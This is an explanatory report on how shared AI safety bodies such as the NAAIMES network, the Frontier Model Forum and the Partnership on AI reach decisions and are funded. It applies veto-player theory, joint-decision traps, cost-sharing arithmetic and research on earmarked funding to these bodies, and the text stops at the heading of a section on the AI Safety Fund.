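# How shared AI safety bodies are funded, governed and blocked

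## What shared AI safety bodies are and how they reach decisions

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or behaviour their developers did not intend. Individual companies and laboratories do much of this work alone, but some of it is done by shared bodies, which are organisations or networks in which several independent companies, governments, universities or charities decide or fund work together. These bodies write guidance on testing AI models, pay for research, and pass information between members who may otherwise compete. Membership is usually voluntary and no member can give orders to the others, so a shared body acts only when enough of the right people agree.

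A body's agenda is defined by both the questions it takes up and those it leaves out. The omissions are harder to see because nobody publishes reports on work that never started.

### A testing guide and who had to agree to it

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes, issued its first joint guide to testing AI models. NAAIMES has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside firms and groups that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. It explains how to pick a benchmark (a standard set of test items), write the test procedure, draw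 out a model's best performance and find faults in the test itself.

Members of what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025, where they also changed the network's name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of the talks in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Most are hard to object to, such as that evaluations need clear objectives and that non-specialists should be able to follow the main findings. It also lists five open questions. One is whether evaluators should work from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Another is how flexible the templates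 for test reports should be, on which the attendees "did not reach consensus".

The UK then took on expanding the agreed points into a fuller document. By July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) described the guide as agreed between the institutes. AISI gives no voting rule. Each institute also answers to a government with its own aims. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the US standards agency NIST, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Agreement between technical staff may therefore not be enough, because their governments' instructions must also allow them to agree.

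The guide excludes adversarial testing of a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can. It also excludes studies of how much more a model helps a person with a task, such as a dangerous one, than an internet search would. It gives no advice on building new evaluations or interpreting results.

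Nothing published shows that the areas on that list were excluded because a member refused to sign. NAAIMES explains that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, points to existing guidance on agents, and leaves open the possibility of later documents on the excluded areas. AISI names agents as a priority for the next round. The handling of the five open questions gives a stronger hint of disagreement. Individual institutes wrote about three of them under their own names: Singapore on testing whole AI systems, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on priorities when money and time are short. AISI lists no such paper on risk models or report templates. A member who cannot get joint agreement, or does not want to wait for it, can still publish alone, but without the other nine members' backing.

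### Four kinds of body

Shared AI safety bodies can also have members other than governments. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose members are firms that build the most advanced AI models. The Partnership on AI's partners include Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF. In a university consortium, companies and academics share a research programme. For example, MIT's Generative AI Impact Consortium, which has safety as one of its interests, has six founding members, including OpenAI and Coca-Cola.

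| Kind of body | Example | Who pays | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company forum | Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, through fees | An operating board of the firms' representatives | Safety practices, research, shared information |
| Mixed-membership nonprofit | Partnership on AI | Companies (53% of revenue) and philanthropy (47%) | Its own board of directors | Guidance, case studies, policy reports |
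| University consortium | MIT's consortium | Founding companies, for at least some projects | University offices lead and administer it | Research by faculty |
| Government network | NAAIMES | Governments, through their own institutes | The members, by agreement | Guidance on testing |

The Partnership on AI is co-funded, which means that two or more funders with different interests pay for one body or programme. Its revenue comes in two roughly equal parts, each from a group of funders. If all the corporate donors left at once, the organisation would lose over half its income. If one company left, it would lose only that company's share.

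### Rules for saying yes

Every decision starts from a status quo, the policy or practice already in place. For the testing guide, the status quo was that each institute had its own methods and evaluators used whatever national documents they found useful. A decision rule sets how many members must back a change before it replaces the status quo.

If a body has ten members and all of them vote, unanimity requires ten yes votes. A simple majority requires more than half, so six votes carry a proposal and five can block it. A qualified majority requires a set share of the votes, above one half but below all. If the share is two thirds, a proposal needs seven votes and four members can block it. Raising the threshold protects members from decisions they dislike, but it also makes the status quo harder to change. If nobody tests for a given danger, a higher threshold makes it harder for the body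 to agree to start.

A decision passes by consensus when no member formally objects, usually without a vote. A lukewarm member can therefore let it through by staying silent, whereas unanimity would require that member to say yes on the record. One objection is enough to stop a proposal under either rule, but consensus leaves less of a record. If a drafter expects an objection and deletes the paragraph beforehand, there is no record of a vote or dissent. This is part of why outsiders find it hard to tell whether members blocked a subject or nobody raised it.

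### Proposing, approving and paying

Voting rules govern the power to approve or reject a proposed text or project. Someone else may hold the power to propose it, and the power to fund it is also separate. People often treat these three powers as one when they discuss who "controls" a body, which hides important differences between them.

In one grant round at the MIT consortium, nearly 250 faculty members submitted 180 proposals. Fifty-five of these, about 30%, won seed grants, and the founding companies were to fund several more. Sponsors could choose only from the projects that faculty had proposed.

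Who drafts a proposal matters even when every member has an equal say in the final decision. NIST noted that the network's February consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft on automated benchmark tests that CAISI had just released for comment. The July guide says that it builds on existing documents, "most notably" NIST AI 800-2, which comes from the same agency. Ten members approved the guide, but one of them had supplied much of the starting material. The American draft may simply have been the most complete one available. Still, whoever writes the first draft narrows the other members' options, because they then mostly choose between accepting it, amending it and having no document.

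Some designs deliberately separate funding from control. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved sound, passing them could become a condition of deployment in the United States. Most of the board would be independent of the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need expensive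 staff and a great deal of computing power.

By September the plan had changed. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undecided. The version with federal oversight had stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, attributes the stall to public opposition from the chief executives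 of Meta and Nvidia.

李 also describes a working group that was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. So even if independent people end up approving the standards, the companies behind the plan will have had a large part in proposing those people.

### Why rivals would share the work

Companies that compete for customers and staff still do some safety research together. The usual explanation is that safety knowledge benefits rivals too. If a company publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, every developer can use it, including those who paid nothing.

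In a hypothetical case, five companies could each gain $4 million from a study that costs $10 million. The total gain would be $20 million, so the study is worth doing, yet no company will spend $10 million alone to gain $4 million. If all five split the bill, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead. But a company that lets the other four pay comes out $4 million ahead, and the four still gain after paying $2.5 million each. A second company can drop out for the same reason, leaving three that pay about $3.3 million each and barely gain. If one more leaves, the remaining two would lose money, so the study doesn't happen. This problem arises whenever a study costs more than it is worth to any one member but less than it is worth to all of them together. Too little of this work gets done unless somebody organises the payments.

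Any of the last three payers in the example can end the project by leaving, whatever the voting rule, and each can ask for changes as a condition of staying. An arrangement that solves the problem of cost can therefore give the members who pay the power to block the project.

The argument has limits, because companies have private reasons to make their own products safe. A developer whose model injures people may lose customers, face lawsuits or prompt new laws. The shortfall should be largest for general knowledge that is expensive to produce and easy to copy, such as testing methods, and smallest for repairs to one company's own model.

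Some information also has little value until several holders combine it. If attackers try the same trick once against each of five developers, each developer sees a single odd event, and only someone with all five logs can see the pattern. Comparing test scores from two laboratories likewise reveals little if they graded answers by different criteria, which is why NAAIMES wants evaluators to use the same criteria when they compare models. Information sharing is one of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates. But sharing also carries risks. A company that reports an incident exposes a weakness to its competitors, and the Canadian institute's paper argues for withholding details that could help somebody do harm, such as data on biological or chemical hazards.

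### What joint control might do

Members who contribute money or secrets will want a say in how the body uses them, which can improve its work. A company that writes the test for its own model may, even in good faith, choose one that the model passes. Rivals, governments and charities that can refuse to approve the test have reason to notice, but whether they do depends on who takes part. Three companies checking one another may catch a test that favours one of them but miss, or welcome, a standard that favours all three over everybody else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the real dispute is over who writes the rules and who gets to take part.

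The same power to refuse also lets a member block any question whose answer would embarrass it. If enough members do this, the body will keep publishing true and useful work, but none of it will address the questions that matter most. This raises the question of when joint control keeps a shared body honest and when it stops the body from studying anything important.

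## How a single member can block a shared decision

Political scientists worked out most of the theory of blocking while studying parliaments and treaties. George Tsebelis (1995) set out the best-known version in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, which compares countries by how easily they can change their policies. In this theory, a veto player is a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. The winset is the set of options that could pass because enough members prefer them to the status quo. Change is possible only if the winset contains at least one option, and even then it isn't guaranteed.

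Under unanimity or consensus, every member is a veto player, meaning it can block a decision alone. No single member has this power under a simple majority, because the others can pass the decision without it. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) treats the whole membership under majority rule as one collective veto player. But if the same majority always forms, each of its members can block a decision. For example, any three parties in a parliament of five equal parties can pass a law, but if three of them govern as a fixed coalition, each of those three can stop it.

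### Five companies and one testing standard

Suppose five companies set a joint standard for testing AI models. Its strictness can range from 0 to 10 and is now 2. The companies' ideal points, the levels each would choose alone, are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Each company votes for either the proposal or the status quo, whichever is nearer its ideal point.

All five companies want a stricter standard than the status quo of 2 and disagree only about how much stricter. The company with an ideal point of 3 accepts a new value only if it is closer to 3 than the status quo is, which means any value between 2 and 4. In general, a company with an ideal point p above 2 accepts values between 2 and 2p − 2. The upper limits for the five companies are therefore 4, 8, 10, 14 and 16, although the scale stops at 10.

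Finding the winset means counting how many companies accept each value. The table gives these counts for a status quo of 2 and for two stricter ones. The end values are excluded because a company is indifferent there.

| Votes required | Can replace a standard of 2 | Can replace a standard of 6 | Can replace a standard of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Between 2 and 10 | Nothing | Between 3 and 9 |
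| Four of five | Between 2 and 8 | Nothing | Between 7 and 9 |
| All five | Between 2 and 4 | Nothing | Nothing |

If the standard starts at 2, a unanimity rule keeps it below 4, even though four of the five companies want at least 5. If four votes are enough, the company that wants 3 can no longer block an increase alone, and the ceiling rises to 8, the highest standard the company that wants 5 will accept. If three votes are enough, the ceiling rises to 10.

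A fixed coalition can undo the effect of a lower threshold. If the companies at 3, 5 and 6 agree to vote only as a bloc, they form a simple majority, but the company at 3 still won't accept anything above 4. The winset would then be the same as under unanimity, even though the rulebook would require only three votes.

Whoever makes the proposal can choose any value in the winset. Under unanimity, if the company at 9 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a value just under 4, while the company at 3 would propose 3. Under a simple majority, the company at 9 could get 9, and the company at 3 could still get 3, since everybody prefers that to 2. The choice of proposer therefore changes the result by less than one step when everyone has a veto, and by six steps when three votes are enough. Because vetoes limit what a member can gain by writing the draft, this is a point in their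 favour in a body like NAAIMES, where one member's draft supplied much of the starting material for the testing guide.

### Adding a veto player

If a sixth company with an ideal point of 4 joins and unanimity still applies, the winset does not change. The new company accepts values between 2 and 6, and the company at 3 had already ruled out everything from 4 upwards. Tsebelis calls this absorption, which happens when a new veto player's position lies among those of the existing ones.

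A newcomer at 2 would have the opposite effect. It would already have the standard it wants, so it would refuse every proposal and the winset would be empty. A newcomer at 2.5 would only lower the ceiling from 4 to 3.

Absorption also holds when members decide several issues at once. If all the existing veto players prefer a proposal to the status quo, their ideal points all lie on the proposal's side of a boundary halfway between the two. A newcomer whose ideal point lies among theirs is also on that side, and so prefers the proposal too. Tsebelis gives the example of France, where a president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle to government decrees. President Mitterrand, who faced a majority from the other side, refused to sign its decrees, so the majority had to introduce the same measures in parliament as laws, which he could not veto.

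The number of members therefore does not show how hard it will be to reach agreement. Ten government institutes with similar views may agree more easily than two with opposed ones. If each institute needs its own ministry's approval, the number of veto players doubles, but only a ministry whose position lies outside the range of the institutes' positions can shrink the winset, the set of changes that every veto player would accept.

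Absorption depends on every member having a veto. If five of the six companies can pass a proposal, the newcomer at 4 affects the outcome. Any five votes must include either the newcomer or the company at 3, so the ceiling is 6, down from 8 when four of the original five votes were enough.

### Distance and cohesion

The winset also tends to shrink as veto players move further apart, but the effect depends on which one moves. With a status quo of 2, if the company at 3 moved to 2.5, the ceiling under unanimity would fall from 4 to 3. If the company at 9 moved to 10 instead, the ceiling would stay at 4, because the position of the company at 3 determines it.

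Members of shared bodies are usually groups themselves, so agreement within each member matters too. Suppose a government's three delegates decide by majority how to vote on a standard that sets how strict the tests are and how much of the results evaluators must publish. Written as (strictness, publication), the delegates' ideal points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), and the status quo is (2, 1), in the middle of the three. A single delegate with an ideal point of (2, 1) would refuse every change. But the delegates at (0, 0) and (4, 0) both prefer (2, 0) to the status quo because it is closer to their ideal points, at a distance of 2 rather than about 2.2. They outvote the third delegate, so the government supports the change.

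A divided member can accept small changes that a united one would veto. This is why Tsebelis lists internal cohesion, along with the number of veto players and the distance between them, among the factors that keep a policy in place. When a group needs a qualified majority, however, cohesion makes change easier. In the example of the five companies, the ceiling with four votes was 8 because the company at 5 would accept nothing higher. If that company moved to 6, nearer the middle of the group, the ceiling would rise to 10.

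### When the strict rule is already in place

The veto helped the company that wanted the weakest standard when the status quo was 2. If the standard is already 6, the same company has to keep a rule twice as strict as it would like, because the companies that prefer 6, 8 and 9 will each veto any looser standard it proposes.

A simple majority would also leave the standard at 6, since two companies want less and two want more. The rules give different results when the standard starts at 9. Three votes could then cut it to just above 3, and four votes could cut it to just above 7. Under unanimity, the company that wants 9 can block any change alone.

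*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) gives real cases of this reversal. In 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions against Iraq. Once the sanctions were in force, lifting them took nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any one permanent member could keep them in place. The treaty on trade in endangered species works similarly, but without a formal veto. Banning trade in a species and lifting the ban each take two thirds of the votes, so just over a third can keep a species protected.

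The order in which a shared AI body makes decisions may matter as much as its voting rule. If companies adopt a demanding standard while they are all worried about the same danger, unanimity makes it hard for any of them to weaken it later, but if they start with a token standard, the least willing member can block attempts to strengthen it.

### The least ambitious programme and the joint-decision trap

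Hovi and Sprinz were examining a well-known claim about treaties that the political scientist Arild Underdal made in a 1980 book on fisheries. Under Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme, if joint management needs the agreement of every significant party and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will take only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law assumes that parties act rationally and care only about their own gains. Underdal accepted that a reluctant party can sometimes be moved by argument, pressure or side payments, but thought that the process still favours those who oppose new joint action.

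This law is the main theoretical basis for the claim that consensus causes lowest-common-denominator drift, in which joint work gradually narrows or weakens towards what the least willing member accepts. Taken literally, the law only sets a ceiling, which is 4 in the example of the five companies. Hovi and Sprinz read it as the stronger prediction that the least ambitious position wins, which would mean a standard of 3. The example supports the ceiling, but it supports the stronger prediction only if the company at 3 also controls the proposal.

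The effect of a block depends largely on the reversion rule, which determines what happens if members fail to agree. Underdal's law assumes that each party then acts alone, as states do before they have a treaty. Tsebelis assumes that an existing policy continues. Fritz Scharpf, in a 1988 article on West German federalism and the European Community, argued that a joint system can move from the first situation to the second as it ages.

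Scharpf studied systems in which central decisions depend directly on the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments. Governments can stay out of such a system at the start, so they join only if they expect to gain, but they cannot easily leave later. If they then disagree, the existing joint policy continues, and a single member that likes it can stop the others from changing it, even after the reasons for it have gone. Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap.

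One of Scharpf's cases was West Germany's subsidy programme for poor regions. The federal government and the states had agreed on economic criteria for choosing the regions, most of them rural or along the eastern border. After the recession of 1974, unemployment in some old industrial regions became much worse than in many of the subsidised areas, but the states could not agree to move the money. The federal government could only get the existing recipients to agree to extra spending elsewhere. Scharpf calls such joint systems "doubly vulnerable" because members may fail to agree on an effective policy and may also have given up the power to act on their own.

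| Theory | If members fail to agree | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Underdal's law | Each member acts alone | Joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic member accepts |
| Tsebelis on veto players | The status quo continues | More veto players, or more distant ones, make change harder in either direction |
| Scharpf on the joint-decision trap | The existing joint policy continues and members cannot easily leave | Policy stays the same while circumstances change |

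For a standard of 2, all three theories predict weak results. They differ once a strict standard exists, because Tsebelis and Scharpf then expect it to survive. Hovi and Sprinz conclude that Underdal's law fits the creation of new arrangements best and the revision of old ones poorly. In their view, unanimity favors the status quo, so it works against ambition only when the status quo is unambitious.

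They also show that the order of voting can change which proposal wins. Suppose only the companies at 3 and 9 have a vote, the status quo is 2, and the two proposals are 3 and 3.8. Both companies prefer either proposal to the status quo. If they vote on 3.8 first, the company at 3 vetoes it, knowing that the other will then accept 3 rather than stay at 2. If they vote on 3 first, the company at 9 vetoes it, knowing that the other will then accept 3.8. So the proposal they vote on last wins, provided that neither company can convince the other that it would refuse a deal it prefers to the status quo. Real negotiators try to convince each other of that, and sometimes they reach no deal.

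Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, blames the failures of the first two decades of climate diplomacy on the attempt to get a binding agreement from nearly every country at once. Negotiators got everyone into the 1992 convention by diluting the text. The Kyoto Protocol narrowed the group to supposedly more ambitious countries but left out those where most of the growth in emissions was occurring. The Copenhagen talks ended in gridlock. Underdal's law describes the convention well, but Kyoto and Copenhagen show that when one party is reluctant, the others may also go ahead without it or achieve nothing.

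### How common vetoes are

Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures that Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn compiled on international environmental regimes, the sets of rules that states agree on for problems such as whaling or air pollution. Unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the decision rules written into these regimes and 79% of those that members use in practice. The whole increase comes from consensus, which rises from 20% to 58%, while unanimity falls from 27% to 21% and qualified majorities from 22% to 8%.

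So members who have the right to outvote one another often choose not to. Scharpf suggests that cautious governments in a small group may prefer unanimity even when a majority vote would suit them today, because they could be in the minority next time. The practice has also spread beyond environmental treaties. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in the use of consensus.

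The 79% probably overstates how often one member can block a decision in practice. If the written rule allows a vote, a member who objects knows that the others could call one and may give way before they do. Consensus therefore protects an objecting member less when a vote is possible. Outsiders can't tell whether a vote is possible in the AI bodies that publish no voting rule.

### Vetoes outside the rulebook

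Underdal narrowed the law in 1998, writing that only pivotal parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without, have a de facto veto. This power to block comes from being indispensable rather than from a voting rule. Who is indispensable depends on the project. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, came into force even though the United States repudiated it. In AI, a company that pays half of a testing programme's costs, or has the only copy of the model to be tested, may be able to stop the programme even if it has no vote.

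Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, explains why equal votes do not remove this kind of power. A state with a good alternative to an organisation cannot credibly promise to follow a rule that hurts it on something it cares about intensely. To keep such states in, organisations develop informal procedures that suit them. *Controlling Institutions* argues that such alternatives matter most where formal rules exist but don't settle everything. Voluntary AI bodies, most of them only a few years old, fit that description. Powerful members also have a reason for restraint, because abusing their privileges makes the organisation less legitimate and less useful to them.

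Voting thresholds can also create vetoes, which are easy to overlook because no clause grants them. When Hovi and Sprinz wrote, some decisions at the International Monetary Fund needed 85% of the votes and the United States had 17%, enough to block them alone. Absences make blocking easier when the number of yes votes required is fixed. If a ten-member body requires six yes votes and three members stay away, six of the remaining seven must agree, so any two of them can block a decision. Tsebelis found the same problem in the European Parliament, where certain amendments needed an absolute majority of all members. With a third of them absent, that meant three quarters of those present. A member who always votes no also increases the share of the other members who must agree.

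*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses Tsebelis's theory to explain the power of AI researchers over their employers, with American work on autonomous weapons as the case. The US government and the managers of several AI organisations wanted wider collaboration, and Belfield suggests they thought only those two parties had to agree. Employees turned out to be a third veto player. In April 2018, some 3,000 people at Google signed an open letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Department of Defense project, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

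The employees had a de facto veto, which Belfield attributes largely to the shortage of skilled staff, who were hard to replace and could easily find work elsewhere. Belfield expected the supply of such people to grow and was unsure whether demand would keep pace, so the analysis reflects conditions when it was written. Such a veto can also be limited. Google's staff could take their own employer out of the project, but they could not stop the government from hiring another company.

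### Why members may want a veto

The classic case for letting a single member block a decision comes from Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They ask which decision rule a rational person would choose before knowing what decisions will come up. The best rule, they argue, is the one with the lowest total of external costs and decision-making costs. External costs are the losses a person expects when others decide against them. These fall as the number of people who must agree rises, and they reach zero under unanimity, because each person can veto any decision that would harm them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which increase as more people must agree.

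Decision-making costs rise especially fast as the voting rule nears unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten and one member demands too much, the others can seek another member's vote instead. If it needs all ten, the others cannot replace any member's vote, so each member has a reason to hold out for more. Buchanan and Tullock also include in these costs the value of agreements that the group never reaches. For a safety body, that would include research that members would have agreed on if they had been less tempted to hold out.

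Suppose a member of a ten-member body expects two yearly costs, one from being outvoted and one from negotiating. If proposals need six votes, being outvoted costs it $40,000 and negotiating costs $5,000, for a total of $45,000. If they need eight, the costs are $15,000 and $12,000, for a total of $27,000. Under unanimity it can't be outvoted, but negotiating costs $50,000. The member should therefore prefer a threshold of eight. If the body can also publish weaknesses in members' models, being outvoted might cost ten times as much. The totals would then be $405,000 with six votes, $162,000 with eight and still $50,000 under unanimity, so the member should insist on unanimity, which gives it a veto.

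Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should not use the same rule for every decision. They expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or other rights, and to accept lower thresholds for ordinary public services. The following chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that a rational person would always prefer unanimity if reaching a decision took no time or effort. By this reasoning, an AI company has a good case for a veto over the release of its secrets, and a much weaker one for a veto over which research questions the body takes up. Without a veto over the release of its secrets, the company might not share them at all, and the body would have nothing to study.

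The calculation counts only the burdens on people who take part in the decision. It leaves out anyone harmed by a badly tested model unless they, or somebody acting for them, are members. The rule that burdens five AI companies least may therefore be a poor one for everybody else.

### Where the theory fits AI bodies badly

Members of a voluntary AI body can leave it, unlike most veto players in the governments for which Tsebelis built the theory. If the company at 3 leaves the group of five, the remaining four can unanimously adopt any standard up to 8. The new standard would not bind the company that left, so if that company's models are the dangerous ones, the stricter standard may protect fewer people than a weaker one the company had signed.

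Easy exit strengthens a member whose money, models or political support the others need, and weakens one they can do without, because they can ignore its threat to leave. Scharpf notes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher won significant policy changes by threatening to leave even the European Community, where exit was far harder, and that the same threat would have been less credible from countries with more to lose. Ambitious members can leave too. A company that wants a standard of 9 may decide that a joint standard of 4 is not worth its time or, worse, that it makes weak testing look respectable.

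The preferences of AI companies are also much harder to observe than those in the example. Scharpf thought hidden preferences were a minor problem in German and European politics because there were few governments and their interests were plain. But an AI company may call a test unreliable because it sincerely believes so or because it expects to fail, and its representative would raise the same technical objections either way.

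*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) describes a general weakness in research on veto players. Researchers can't measure preferences directly, so they infer them from behaviour and then use them to explain the same behaviour. If they can also choose which groups count as veto players, they can almost always make the theory fit. Ganghof's example is a study of British pension reform, in which the government made concessions that a single, powerful veto player should not have needed to make. The study made the theory fit by treating the government as several players.

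The NAAIMES testing guide left out several kinds of evaluation, but this doesn't show that a member blocked them. An institute may have preferred an outcome close to the status quo, but the only evidence for that would be the omission itself, which a shortage of time explains equally well. Showing that a member blocked something requires evidence from before the decision, such as a draft containing the missing material or a written objection to it.

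Ghanghof also points out that Tsebelis rules out side payments and assumes that members give every issue equal weight. Without these assumptions, even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different things. One company might accept stricter tests in return for more confidentiality. Such trades give a shared body more room to act than it would have if members disagreed only about strictness. Hovi and Sprinz report that Britain eventually gave way on a European directive on large combustion plants after other governments compensated its former allies.

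Finally, members of AI bodies can usually act alone while they wait for the others. In the example, the company at 9 would not be limited to a standard of 2. It could test its own models at 9 and support a joint standard only because it wants its competitors to test more. This is closer to Underdal's reversion rule than to Scharpf's, and it removes half of the double vulnerability that Scharpf describes, because members keep their own means of acting. Three of the government institutes acted alone by publishing separately on questions that NAAIMES had left open.

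Some work requires several developers, though. For example, no developer can detect an attack pattern alone if it shows up only in several companies' combined logs. If one company refuses to share its log, the others cannot get it by lowering the number of votes required.

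## How funding steers what a shared body studies

Funders can shape a shared body's agenda before any proposal reaches a vote, because staff rarely design a study without some idea of who will pay for it. A funder can therefore steer the body without objecting to anything or even having a vote.

The conditions on the money matter as much as the amount. A shared body may spend pooled money on any part of its work, while earmarked money is for a topic, project or recipient that the funder chose in advance.

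### Fees and earmarks

Membership fees are normally pooled, so no member can direct its own fee to a particular study. Fees instead steer a body towards the interests its members share. The fee-funded Frontier Model Forum lists four workstreams in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and the frameworks that developers use to manage severe risks. Developers have good reasons to want answers on all four. They might all be unhappy with a study of whether competition makes developers cut their testing short, even though that question also concerns every member.

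An earmark can leave a body's agenda unchanged, even though it appears to give the funder firmer control. Suppose a body plans to spend $3 million of its $8 million in pooled money on biosecurity, and a new funder adds $2 million for biosecurity only. The staff can spend the new money on biosecurity and move $2 million of pooled money to other work, so biosecurity still gets $3 million. The earmark forces a change only if it is larger than what the body would have spent on the topic anyway.

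Earmarks also take work to administer. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compares aid projects that had at least some earmarked money with projects that ran on core funds, which are pooled. It covers 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four similar organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Evaluators rated the World Bank's work on earmarked projects 0.06 points lower on a scale from 1 to 6, after adjusting for country, sector and year. Supervising those projects cost about 1.5 times as much. Heinzel and colleagues attribute this to the staff time spent raising the money, looking after donors and reporting to them.

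The fall in ratings is small, little more than 1% of the scale's range. It was statistically significant at only two of the five organisations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank, and it disappeared when the measure was whether projects achieved their aims. The extra cost is more striking, but that result comes only from the World Bank. To check whether donors were just earmarking money for pet projects that were already weak, Heinzel and colleagues used the fact that some types of loan attract far more earmarked money than others. The lower ratings and the extra cost both remained. These results suggest that a small safety body with many earmarked grants would spend a good part of its staff time on its funders, though they don't show that earmarks distort a body's choice of topics.

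### Matching offers

A funder can direct more money than it gives by asking the body to match its contribution. Suppose five funders give $2 million each, for a budget of $10 million. Four give pooled money, but the fifth will pay only if the body adds $2 million of pooled money to its chosen topic. That topic then gets $4 million, so a funder that supplies 20% of the budget directs 40% of it. A quarter of the other four funders' money goes to a topic none of them chose.

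The body might still be right to accept. It has $8 million to spend as it likes if it refuses, or $6 million plus $4 million for the topic if it accepts. Accepting means giving up $2 million of unrestricted money for $4 million of work on the topic, which is worthwhile if a dollar spent on the topic does more than half as much good as a dollar spent on the body's own priorities. So a body that only wants to do the most good with its money will accept some offers for topics it considers second-rate.

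If the body already planned to spend $2 million on the topic, the match costs it nothing. But the staff cannot then move pooled money elsewhere, as they could with a plain earmark. This is a legitimate reason for a funder to ask for a match, since its gift might otherwise pay for something else.

The effect grows quickly if other funders copy the idea, each with a different topic.

| Funders that demand a match | Share of the budget they supply | Share they direct | Left for the body to allocate |
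|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $10 million |
| One | 20% | 40% | $6 million |
| Two | 40% | 80% | $2 million |
| Three | 60% | The body cannot meet all three offers | – |

With three such funders, only $4 million of pooled money remains to meet $6 million of conditions. The body must turn somebody down.

### Computing power and access to models

Companies also give computing power and access to their models. These gifts can support only certain kinds of research, because computing credits cannot fund interviews and access to one company's model does not help anyone study another's.

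Donations of computing also change what research costs a shared body. Suppose a benchmark study needs $300,000 of computing and $200,000 of staff time, while a study of how people use chatbots at work needs $500,000 of staff time. If a company donates the computing, the body can run five benchmark studies for the cash price of two workplace studies. A sensible manager will then run more benchmarks, even though the company has not told the staff what to study.

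Access is harder to replace than money. A body that loses a grant can look for another funder, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased model or to records of how people use a released one. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes an unusual position for a science, in which technology companies hold the data on their own products' effects, pay for much of the research, and may face regulation because of the results. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several experts in AI safety and ethics doubted the rigour and neutrality of research by companies, but the study also stresses the value of companies' data and research staff.

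### Renewals and unwritten proposals

Funders who pay year by year can let a grant lapse if they dislike a study, without rejecting the study. If one of five equal funders leaves, the body must cut a fifth of its spending, and its director will consider that risk well before the renewal date.

In at least one neighbouring field, some researchers have long relationships with funders. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they counted the years in which Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had funded or collaborated with that author, then added the totals for the four companies together. The average was 1.27 years and the maximum was 33. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years counted. Companies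 may be rewarding researchers who cause no trouble, or they may be returning to the most capable ones.

Staff can also drop a topic because they expect a refusal. Suppose they can write ten proposals a year, and they believe funders approve 70% of ordinary proposals but only 10% of those on a sensitive topic. A study of the sensitive topic would have to be seven times as valuable as an ordinary one to be worth proposing. The staff may be wrong about the 10%, but they won't find out unless they submit such proposals.

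Funders' influence on what a shared body studies is the hardest kind to observe. Asking people about it may not help much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* warns that researchers in surveys and interviews may ignore the outside influences on their own agendas.

### The AI Safety Fund

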